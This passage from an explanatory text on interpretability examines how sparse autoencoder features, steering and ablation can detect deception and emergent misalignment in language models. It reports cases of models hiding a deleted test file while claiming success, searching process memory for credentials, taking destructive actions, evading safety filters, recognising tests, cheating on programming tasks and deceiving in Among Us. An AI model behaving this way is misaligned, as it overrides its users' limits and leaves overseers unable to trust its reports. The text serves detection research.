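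The researchers conclude that unlabelled activity, taken together, may be more useful for assessing risk than features chosen by label. But the two approaches were tested on different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. The features that best separated the groups in the smaller model were for quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. We would expect all of these in a response that places a trade, so the plots may show the difference between trading and refusing to trade. Making an illegal trade is misconduct, but it does not require lying. The researchers also reported the separation as a pattern in plots, without measuring how accurately it would classify new responses.

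The experiments have other weaknesses, most of which DeLeeuw and colleagues set out themselves:

- The prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly and that winning is its only concern. The lies are therefore poor evidence of what a model would do unprompted.
- Most models had few trials, with between 2 and 30 each, so differences between their rates of lying are unreliable.
- The researchers lost some of their records when a website they were using closed down.
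- Some of the models were compressed versions, whose internal activity may differ from that of the originals.

None of this makes the labels reliable, because the models did lie and the researchers knew which statements were false, but it does limit how far the result extends. Anthropic worked with a much more capable model and found its monitoring features by comparing pairs of texts instead of searching automatic labels for keywords. These differences may explain much of the gap between the results. A feature chosen by comparison has at least been shown to distinguish deceptive text from similar honest text.

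Anthropic's SAE can also miss concepts. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had instructions not to modify any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active as it did so. The verbaliser also indicated, on about 10 per cent of the tokens, that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this. The researchers suspect the dictionary may have been too small to learn one.

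### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a deception feature is a better detector than any described so far. It flags 80 per cent of deceptive transcripts and only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 0.1 per cent of all transcripts are deceptive, the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.001}{0.80 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.074$$

In 100,000 transcripts, the feature would flag 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged transcripts would be deceptive.

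The flag is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 80, compared with about 1.02 for the existence of a deception feature in the earlier example. It raises the probability of deception from 0.1 per cent to 7.4 per cent, which is more than enough to justify reading the transcript but far from enough to conclude that the model deceived someone.

Real misbehaviour can be rarer than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If deceptive transcripts were that rare, the same detector would flag 8 deceptive transcripts in every 100,000, along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be right.

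When deception is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than detecting more lies does. If 0.1 per cent of transcripts are deceptive, a feature that flags 80 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest will be right in about 7 per cent of its flags. Catching every deceptive transcript would raise that share only to 9 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.08 per cent, with detection still at 80 per cent, would raise it to about half. It is therefore important to reduce false alarms by discarding transcripts in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it.

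### Watching many features at once

Researchers rarely watch a single feature, and every additional one has its own false alarms. If each of *k* features flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, independently of the others, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

The table applies this to the example with 100 deceptive transcripts in 100,000, and assumes that the features together catch all 100.

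| Features | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | about 10% | 1% |
| 100 | about 63% | 0.16% |

With 100 deception features, at least one would be active in most harmless transcripts, so the fact that one was active would be almost no evidence of deception.

Real features are not independent, so the share of harmless transcripts they flag together depends on how much they overlap. If ten features each flag 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, the combined share could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if they all flag the same ones, to 10 per cent, if they never overlap. Researchers can measure this share by running all the features on transcripts they know to be harmless, and can reduce it by raising the threshold for flagging. But to keep the total near 1 per cent with 100 independent features, each could flag only about 0.01 per cent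 of harmless transcripts, and at that threshold it would probably miss many more lies.

Another option is to flag a transcript only when several features are active in it. If ten independent features each flag 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, at least three will flag the same harmless transcript only about 0.01 per cent of the time. But features that have split from the same concept tend to become active for the same reason, so three features for secrecy may be no stronger evidence than one. Several suspicious features were active in each of the Mythos Preview cover-ups, and they may not have been independent.

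A similar problem arises when researchers already know that something went wrong and search a transcript for features that might explain it. In the database session, the reported features included ones for a "point of no return", rationalising theft and "just following orders". All of them fit the story, but many other labels would have fitted too. Researchers can check this by searching harmless sessions of the same length and kind equally thoroughly, then having someone who does not know which sessions are which judge how suspicious the active features look.

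### Activation frequency as a measure

The share of transcripts in which a deception feature is active depends heavily on what the model is reading and writing, so it doesn't reliably measure how deceptive the model is. Suppose a feature is active in 30 per cent of conversations about crime fiction and 0.2 per cent of other conversations. If 1 per cent of conversations are about crime fiction, the feature is active in about 0.5 per cent of all conversations. If 10 per cent are, it is active in about 3.2 per cent. The frequency is more than six times higher because users asked for more crime fiction, with no change in the model.

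Measured frequency can depend heavily on the sample, as results on evaluation awareness (the recognition that a situation is a test) show. Using the verbaliser and the model's own text instead of SAE features, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6 per cent of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated safety tests, compared with about 0.3 per cent, or seven of roughly 2,700 turns, in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. The difference is informative because the model was in fact being tested in the first setting. But a single figure for how often the model suspects a test would be meaningless without a description of the sample.

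How often a signal appears also depends on the unit counted. In the same results, about 29 per cent of individual conversations in the safety tests contained some awareness that the model did not voice, as did a majority of full investigations, each of which could include several conversations. Longer text gives a signal more chances to appear. If a feature has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being active at any token, it will be active somewhere in about 1 per cent of 1,000-token transcripts and about 39 per cent of 50,000-token transcripts. A model that works on longer tasks could therefore look much more deceptive just because its transcripts are longer.

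The choice of threshold can even reverse which of two models has the higher frequency. Suppose a feature is above zero in 8 per cent of one model's transcripts and 4 per cent of another's, but reaches a strength of 5 in 0.1 per cent of the first model's and 0.5 per cent of the second's. Deception may come up in passing more often in the first model's transcripts but be central more often in the second's. A percentile threshold set separately for each model would hide this difference, because about 1 per cent of each model's transcripts would be above its own 99th percentile.

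Feature splitting also affects measured frequency. If a lying feature splits into two equally active ones, as in the earlier toy model, tracking only one of them would make lying seem half as common. Giving each its own 99th-percentile threshold could flag nearly twice as many transcripts as before. Measuring the activity of the whole family at a fixed activation strength avoids both mistakes.

Even a well-measured frequency is not the frequency of deception. If a detector flags a share *s* of deceptive transcripts and a share *a* of harmless ones, and flags a share *r* overall, the share that is deceptive is

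$$p = \frac{r - a}{s - a}$$

In the earlier example, *r* is 1.079 per cent, *s* is 80 per cent and *a* is 1 per cent, which correctly gives 0.1 per cent. But if the true false alarm rate were 1.05 per cent, the same number of flags would mean only about 0.04 per cent of transcripts were deceptive. A rate of 1.08 per cent would account for every flag without any deception. To measure rare deception this way, researchers would need to know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, on the same kind of text the model produces in use.

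## What steering and removing a feature show

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and still have no function. A deception feature, for example, could be active every time a model lies without influencing the lie. To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and see what the model does.

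### Three causal claims

"This feature causes deception" could mean any of three things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the feature on can produce deception | Fix it at a high strength on prompts the model normally answers honestly | The model starts to deceive |
| Its natural activity contributes to deception | Set it to zero in cases where it was active and the model deceived someone | The model deceives less often |
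| Deception would not occur without it | Set it to zero across a wide range of cases where the model deceives | The model stops deceiving but can still do the rest of the task |

Suppose a model deceives its user in 20 of 100 test conversations, and setting a feature to zero reduces this to 14. The feature contributes to deception, but the model can deceive without it. Suppose also that setting the feature to ten times its highest natural strength makes the model lie in all 100 conversations. Forcing the feature on can produce deception, but we can't tell from this result alone whether it caused any of the original 20 lies, since it might have been inactive during all of them.

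A feature can also be necessary for a lie without representing dishonesty. Removing a feature that represents failed tests might stop a model from lying about them, because the model would no longer represent the failures. But it would also need that feature to report the failures honestly.

A disposition to deceive is about what a model would do without interference, so the most relevant claim is that the feature's natural activity contributes to deception. This claim is harder to test than whether steering can produce a lie, because researchers first need cases in which the model deceives someone of its own accord.

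### What the interventions change

Templeton and colleagues split the activity vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves. They fix one feature at a chosen strength *s* in the reconstruction, leave the error alone, and pass the sum to the later layers:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (s - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablation sets *s* to zero, which subtracts the feature's current contribution. Templeton and colleagues steered at every token but ablated at one token at a time.

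In the toy example from the beginning, the activity vector was (2.1, 0.6, 0.8), and feature 2 had a strength of 0.9 along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Ablating feature 2 gives (2.1, 0.06, 0.08). A tenth of the original activity along that direction remains because the SAE underestimated it. So even a perfectly executed ablation can leave some of the information it is supposed to remove.

Now suppose that the highest natural strength of feature 2 is 2, and researchers fix it at five times that. The vector becomes (2.1, 6.06, 8.08), which is more than four times as long as before. Language models generally rescale this vector before the next layer reads it, so each entry's effect depends on its share of the vector's length. The first entry, which comes from feature 1, falls from 90 per cent of the length to 20 per cent. Strong steering therefore weakens other things the model was representing,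 as well as adding the feature.

### The 2024 steering experiments

Templeton and colleagues fixed the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation and let Claude 3 Sonnet reason in a scratchpad before answering. The model planned there to lie to the user and keep a secret. This is good evidence that forcing the feature on can produce deceptive planning, at least on that prompt.

They also tried to make a dishonest answer honest. They asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do while the word is still in the conversation. Without steering, it claimed to have forgotten. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they fixed that feature at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

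The original answer may not have been deceptive in the strict sense, since the model may have been playing along with an odd request. But the steered answers show that it could have described its own abilities correctly, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the false answer.

Neither of the features that corrected the answer has a deception label. The internal-conflict feature was already active before the false answer, and amplifying it led to a true one. Someone who knew only about the earlier activity might have guessed that the feature helped produce the false answer. The experiment amplified the feature rather than removing it, so we don't know what effect its natural activity had.

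### Why extreme strengths say little about tendencies

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features to values outside their natural range to get interesting results. They mostly used strengths between −10 and 10 times a feature's natural maximum, where a negative strength adds the feature's direction in reverse. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

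They suspect that a single feature must be steered so strongly because it would normally be active alongside several related ones. A model that was really planning to keep a secret might have moderate activity in features for secrecy, other people's beliefs and the risk of discovery. Steering only one of these might take five times its natural strength to have the same effect. If so, a high multiple is not by itself a sign that the behaviour is artificial.

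Steering a feature to many times its maximum activation puts the model in a state it may never reach on its own. In one experiment, setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made Claude alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers say this does not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, and compare it to forcing the model to do something its training taught it to resist strongly. Setting the scam-email feature to ten times its maximum made Claude write a scam it would otherwise have refused.

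Some invented results show how little an extreme strength can reveal about a tendency:

| Strength of secrecy feature | Model A lies | Model B lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Half its maximum | 0% | 15% |
| Its maximum | 1% | 40% |
| Five times its maximum | 90% | 90% |

A steering test at five times the feature's maximum activation could not distinguish these models, but they behave very differently at strengths the feature might reach in use. Model B is more worrying if the feature does reach those strengths when the model has information to conceal.

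Lying under extreme steering is weak evidence of misalignment if well-behaved models do it almost as often as misaligned ones. They plausibly would, because almost any capable model can write a lie, and steering can make it do so even when it otherwise wouldn't.

Extreme steering is better evidence about the feature itself. Templeton and colleagues tried to steer the model towards secrecy with a simpler direction, the average difference in activity between a few examples with and without the concept. This did not produce useful results, but steering with the SAE feature did. This suggests that the secrecy feature is connected to the model's secretive behaviour and doesn't just respond to words about secrecy.

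The evidence is stronger still when steering a feature in opposite directions has opposite effects. Setting the feature for code errors to three times its maximum activation made Claude report an error in a correct program. Setting it to −5 times its maximum made Claude ignore a real bug and predict what the program would have printed without the bug. A feature that made a model lie when amplified and confess when suppressed would be a stronger candidate for a role in deception than the secrecy feature.

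### Active features and influential features

Ablation tests a feature at its natural strength, but researchers have to run the model again for every active feature at every token. Attribution is a cheaper estimate of the same effect. It measures how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for one next token over another, on the assumption that small changes in the feature have proportional effects:

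$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A - \ell_B)\cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the logits of the two tokens, the scores the model turns into probabilities. The term in brackets is how much the difference between the logits would rise per unit of the feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the number of units.

Suppose one feature has a strength of 8 and each unit adds 0.05 to the difference, so its attribution is 0.4. Another has a strength of 2, but each unit adds 0.9, so its attribution is 1.8. Selecting only by strength would pick the less influential feature.

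Templeton and colleagues give one example in which a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured which features made it prefer "Sacramento" to "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all sensible steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

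They then changed the question to ask about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So the ablation results depended on what was needed to answer the question, not just on which features were related to the topic.

Templeton and colleagues call the capital-city case "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, the top features were sometimes about trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the influential features mostly reflected the input or output words, with no interesting intermediate steps. Across the capital-city prompt and one about a character's emotions, a feature's attribution correlated with the effect of ablating it at about 0.81, and its activity at about 0.12. Two prompts are too few to show that these figures are typical, but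 even one clear case shows that the most active features need not be the most influential.

Attribution is harder to apply to deception because a lie seldom depends on one token. If a model has to complete "All tests" with "passed" or "failed", attribution could identify the features that favour the false word. But a model can also mislead someone with a paragraph of true sentences, where there may be no single pair of tokens to compare.

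Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during two cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, but it gave no results from steering or removing those features in those sessions. The activations are good evidence of what the model was representing, but it is unknown whether the model would have hidden its actions without those features.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

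A feature's activity and its influence on the model can differ because they depend on different parts of the SAE. As Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a feature's encoder weights read from the residual stream and determine when the feature is active. The feature's decoder direction is what it writes back. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes what the feature reads, but the feature's effect on the model depends on what it writes and how later layers use that output.

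To study how features affect the model's output, Liu and Deng used only the weights to predict which output tokens each feature promotes. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They then tested features like this by setting each to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measuring the change in the logit of the token it was predicted to promote most.

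For comparison, they removed another feature of the same size that was active at the same place but did not promote any coherent group of tokens. The predicted feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect on the logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. A change of 0.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 0.1 by about 1.1.

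The method works best for features tied to particular words, which were about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models under the researchers' thresholds. A feature can also have effects that a list of words wouldn't show, such as changing which earlier tokens the current token attends to, or making later tokens attend to it more. For example, a feature labelled "concealment" could make a model attend more to its instructions. The model might then hide a problem or report it, depending on those instructions.

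### How amplifying a transgression feature can prevent the transgression

The clearest evidence that a feature's label doesn't reveal its effects comes from another session with an early version of Mythos Preview. The user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with cryptographic proof of who made it). The model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the source code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it.

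A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off during the session, most strongly when the model suggested using low-level tools to read the memory. If this feature drove the behaviour, the model should have searched for credentials more when the feature was amplified and less when it was suppressed.

Anthropic steered the feature at a range of strengths and measured how often the model kept searching memory and how often it refused. Suppressing the feature reduced searching because the model didn't consider looking in memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means. Moderate amplification also reduced searching, but because the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

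| Steering | Searching for credentials | What the model tended to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature | Less | Ordinary attempts at the task |
| Amplify the feature | Less | Refuse and flag the danger |

One intervention made the model less likely to think of the dangerous action, while the other seems to have made it more likely to recognise the action as dangerous. A researcher who measured only the rate of searching would miss this difference, because both interventions produced the same improvement.

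In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the rate of misaligned actions, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic describes these non-monotonic results without publishing the curves, so it is hard to judge how common or large they were.

Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the content of a forbidden action and the idea that it is bad. A small increase in activity makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to do it, while a large increase triggers something like guilt, which leads to a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic cites the small similarity, described earlier, between the risky-code feature and vectors for negative, intense emotions, which is consistent with the explanation but only weakly supports it.

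A simple invented model shows how the same mechanism could produce all these results. Suppose that a feature's change in strength, *s*, adds *s* to the pressure to act, and that once *s* passes some threshold *t*, each further unit adds 3 to the pressure to refuse. Starting from a pressure to act of 1, the net pressure is

$$1 + s - 3\max(0,\, s - t)$$

| Change in strength | Refusal starts at *t* = 0 | Refusal starts at *t* = 1 |
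|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |

When refusal starts at zero, changing the feature in either direction reduces the pressure to act, as in the credentials case, but when refusal starts at 1, the pressure rises before it falls, as in the other settings. A model with an adjustable threshold can fit almost any pattern, though, so the fit is not strong evidence that the model is right. The best support for Anthropic's account is that refusals rose as the searching fell.

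The refusals may also result from steering the model into an unnatural state. Anthropic says the suppression occurs well below the strengths at which the model's writing breaks down, but a model can write coherently in a state it would never reach by itself. The published curve for the credentials case gives steering strength as a fraction of the average size of the residual stream, not as a multiple of the feature's natural maximum, so it doesn't show whether the refusals begin at strengths the feature reaches on its own.

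In 2024, Templeton and colleagues noted that their results could mislead if a feature's effects diverged from its activation pattern, but they reported no sign of this. The Mythos Preview results look like an example. More activity in a feature for concealment or rule-breaking could mean that a model is closer to breaking a rule or closer to refusing. The feature's label doesn't indicate which, and the answer may depend on the situation and the steering strength.

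Suppressing a deception feature to make a model safer could make the model deceive more in settings where the feature mainly acts as a warning. Similarly, if a feature for unsafe actions is more active in one model than in another, the first model may be either more reckless or more careful.

#### Results for emotions and destructive actions

Experiments with emotion vectors also gave an unexpected result. Anthropic took transcripts in which an early version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue under different kinds of steering.

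Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model think less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Steering with directions for perfectionist, cautious or analytical characters also reduced destructive actions, as one would expect from their names. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

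These directions did not come from an SAE, but Anthropic also examined transcripts without steering, a useful check that the 2024 steering results lack. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, before destructive actions than before the model paused to think in similar sessions. These differences are in the same direction as the steering effects, which makes it more plausible that the representations contribute to the behaviour in normal use. However, some other difference between the sessions could explain both the activations and the behaviour.

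Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. It found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and how much its activity had shifted. Researchers who found that a feature promoted deception in one version of a model would have to test it again in the next version.

### Detecting deception without controlling it

Features can also be good at detecting deception but useless for preventing it. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of the same name. Each game has five crewmates, who complete tasks on a spaceship, and two impostors, who try to kill them without being caught. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to throw out.

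The researchers gave the models the rules but no examples of deception and no instructions about personality. The models playing impostors developed deceptive strategies on their own. In one game, an impostor that had just killed a player planned to call an emergency meeting to draw attention to someone else.

The paper distinguishes lying, or intentionally saying something false, from deception, which can use true statements or actions. To make another player look guilty, an impostor might accurately report that the player went to the weapons room. A method that stopped impostors from making false statements could therefore leave much of their deception intact.

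Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found features using a set of factual questions and answers separate from the game. They told the model to pretend to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other, and chose the features that differed most between the two versions. They then tested whether those features could distinguish impostors from crewmates in the game. Two did so very well, but steering with these features did not make the model lie less.

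The features may have succeeded at detection by tracking the model's assigned role rather than lying. The model's instructions state that role, and the test measured how well the features identified it. A feature that tracked "I am the impostor" would do well even when an impostor was telling the truth to gain trust. Turning that feature down might not reduce deception, since the model could still read its role in the instructions.

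The same experiments provide some evidence that more than a player's role is detectable. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activity directly. When applied only to speech, a probe ranked a random impostor's statement above a random crewmate's about 98 per cent of the time. Across all actions, most of which were not speech, the figure was 65 per cent. If the probe detected only the role, we might expect it to do similarly well in both cases. However, speech also gives a probe much more text to work with, and these results are for probes, not for the two SAE features.

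### Irrelevance and redundancy

If removing or suppressing a feature doesn't reduce lying, the feature may be irrelevant to the lie, or it may be one of several things that can each produce it. Suppose a model lies whenever feature A or feature B is active. In one conversation both are active, along with feature C, which has no influence on the lie. Removing any one of the three would leave the lie in place.

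| Features set to zero | Does the model lie? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| C | Yes |
| A and B | No |

Removing feature A gives the same result as removing feature C, even though A can cause lying and C cannot. Forcing each feature on would distinguish them on a prompt where the model is normally honest and none of the features is active, because A would make the model lie and C would have no effect. Finding that removing a feature doesn't reduce lying is therefore much weaker evidence that the feature is irrelevant than finding that neither removing it nor forcing it on changes the model's honesty.

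Redundancy seems quite likely in practice, for several reasons:

- A larger dictionary may have split one deception feature into many, so that removing one leaves the others to carry the same information.
- The SAE's error, which steering leaves alone, may contain part of the concept.
- The model may have settled on the lie in an earlier layer, and sent the decision forward by several routes.
- The plan may already be in the text. The impostors in *Among Us* write down their thoughts before they speak, so a model that has written "avoid suspicion" can read its own plan back after researchers have suppressed the feature.

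Researchers could test the last possibility by suppressing the feature while the model is planning and, separately, while it is answering. If the lie disappeared only in the first case, the feature would matter for forming the plan but not for carrying it out.

Removing a whole group of related features would test redundancy better than removing one, but a larger intervention also damages the model more. If a model stops lying because it can no longer follow the game, it has not become more honest. Some of the steering in *The Secret Agenda* had this problem.

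Both explanations remain possible for the two *Among Us* features. But the result is evidence against the view that either feature simply turns lying on or off, at least at the strengths the researchers tried.

A feature that has no influence on lying can still be useful evidence that a model is lying, just as smoke is evidence of fire without causing it. Failed steering therefore doesn't reduce the likelihood ratio of the feature's activity in the setting where researchers measured it, but the feature may be less reliable in other settings. If it is only a side effect of one way of deceiving people, a model that uses another way may never activate it.

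## Comparing misaligned models with their aligned counterparts

Suppose a secrecy feature has an average strength of 0.19 while a model answers questions. This is no evidence that the model is disposed to deceive, because an honest model might have the same average. The likelihood ratio depends on how often models without that disposition show the same average, which researchers can learn only by measuring such models.

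Apart from the misalignment itself, the two models should be as similar as possible. Differences in model or dictionary size can change the features for reasons unrelated to deception. If one model has had more training as an assistant, its features for refusals or polite advice may be more active. It is therefore best to train two copies of the same model on similar material, vary only what is supposed to create the misalignment, and apply the same SAE to both.

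Suppose the secrecy feature's average strength is 0.10 in the original model, 0.19 in a copy trained on harmful medical advice, and 0.16 in a copy trained on sound answers to the same questions. Of the 0.09 increase in the copy trained on harmful advice, 0.06 would then be due to medical training in general and only 0.03 to the advice being harmful.

### How OpenAI made its misaligned models

The best-known comparison of this kind is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. It followed a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

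The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and did the same with secure and insecure code. Within a subject, the copies differed mainly in the quality of the answers they were trained on.

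The researchers then tested each copy on 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

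A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Scores contain very little information about how to be malicious, so the researchers suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

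### Finding the features that changed

The researchers looked for the features responsible in six steps:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before post-training.
2. Run the 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and average each feature's strength over the tokens, leaving out the system message (the developer's standing instructions).
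3. Rank the features by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned copies, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
5. Steer with each of the 40 at a range of strengths, from 5 to 75 per cent of the typical size of the layer's activity. Use the highest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers are incoherent.
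6. Select the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment, and interpret them from the texts that activate them most.

The "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. It responds to the quotations from morally questionable characters mentioned earlier, and also to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless request about 96 per cent of the time.

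The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the feature made it misaligned, and subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment in the misaligned copies, while at least 90 per cent of answers remained coherent. When a user offered the steered model one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people.

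This is much stronger evidence than the existence of a feature, but a feature that perfectly separates a limited sample can still make errors. Suppose a feature increases in all of 30 misaligned models and none of 30 aligned ones. The true detection rate could still be as low as about 90 per cent and the false alarm rate as high as about 10 per cent, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 9. The feature might also do worse on a different model, because the OpenAI models were all variants of GPT-4o and the researchers chose the feature using some of the models and prompts on which it performed so well.

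The toxic persona feature may be more sensitive to misalignment than the test prompts. When the researchers mixed wrong answers into correct ones, misalignment appeared once 25 to 75 per cent of the training data was wrong, depending on the subject. The feature became noticeably more active at only 5 per cent, when measured misalignment was still zero. This could be an early warning of a tendency that the 44 prompts failed to bring out, or a false alarm about a model that would never act misaligned. More varied tests of the 5 per cent models could help to distinguish between these explanations.

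### Why a persona feature was more informative than a deception feature

None of the ten features in the main experiment has a deception label. Several concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice, and others concern fiction or scathing reviews. One likely reason for the absence of deception labels is that the test rewarded open malice. A model that tells a user to rob a bank is not hiding anything, so a representation of concealment would be of little use in producing that answer.

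A persona also explains why narrow training has such broad effects. A malicious or mocking character would give bad advice about cars, health and money, so becoming more like that character makes a model more likely to produce all the wrong answers in its training data. The researchers tested this by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without any fine-tuning. The steered model predicted wrong answers better in every advice dataset and correct answers worse in almost all of them. Training on wrong answers therefore directly rewards activity in this feature.

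The misaligned versions of o3-mini provide evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE. In their written reasoning, they sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or mentioned characters from well-known jailbreaks by name.

The researchers did find a deception feature when they studied a different flaw, cheating on programming tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of this cheating, such as changing or skipping the tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test. But it was more likely than a copy trained on honest solutions to claim to have answers that required tools it didn't have, to remove safety oversight, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

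One of the 100 features that increased most on those three tests responds to conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature increased all three kinds of misbehaviour, and it was the second most effective feature for producing false claims about tools. The toxic persona feature increased the other two kinds of misbehaviour but not false claims about tools.

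This is some of the best evidence in favour of deception features, because it combines a matched comparison with a causal test. The researchers call it preliminary, though, and a model that answers confidently without the tool it needs may be guessing rather than lying strategically. The results also show that the most informative feature depends on the flaw, since monitoring only deception features could miss an openly malicious model, and monitoring only the toxic persona feature could miss one that had mainly learned to bluff.

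### Features behind misaligned answers

A feature can become more active during harmful training without causing any harm. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore tried to find influential features more directly. They took a model fine-tuned on false health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. They then used a version of the attribution method described earlier that works for whole answers instead of single tokens. It measures how far the activity along a feature's direction is above its average over many prompts, and how that activity affects the loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. For each direction, they subtracted the contribution to the aligned answer from the contribution to the misaligned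 one.

Suppose the activity along one direction is 3 above average, and each unit lowers the loss on the misaligned answer by 0.2 and raises the loss on the aligned one by 0.1. Its contributions to the two answers are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Another direction is 10 above average but lowers both losses by 0.05 per unit, so its contributions are both 0.5 and the difference is zero. The second direction would rank higher by activity, even though it doesn't make the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

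The top 100 features by difference in contribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by difference in activity. The top feature was for provocative, extreme language, so searching labels for "deception" would have missed it. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent. It was also the top feature in a separate experiment on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, where it increased that behaviour by 40 per cent.

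Some features can also be less active in misaligned models than in their aligned counterparts. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply and seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and less than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent.

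Suppressing the features that had become less active often worked poorly as a way to make the original model misaligned, so OpenAI describes these features as protective and the misaligned persona features as active drivers. A search for features that have become more active would miss the protective ones, even though losing them might contribute to misalignment.

### A replication in four open models

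In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen. They fine-tuned copies of each model on either harmful or harmless answers about medicine, law and security, then compared the two versions directly. This comparison should mostly cancel out changes that came only from learning about medicine.

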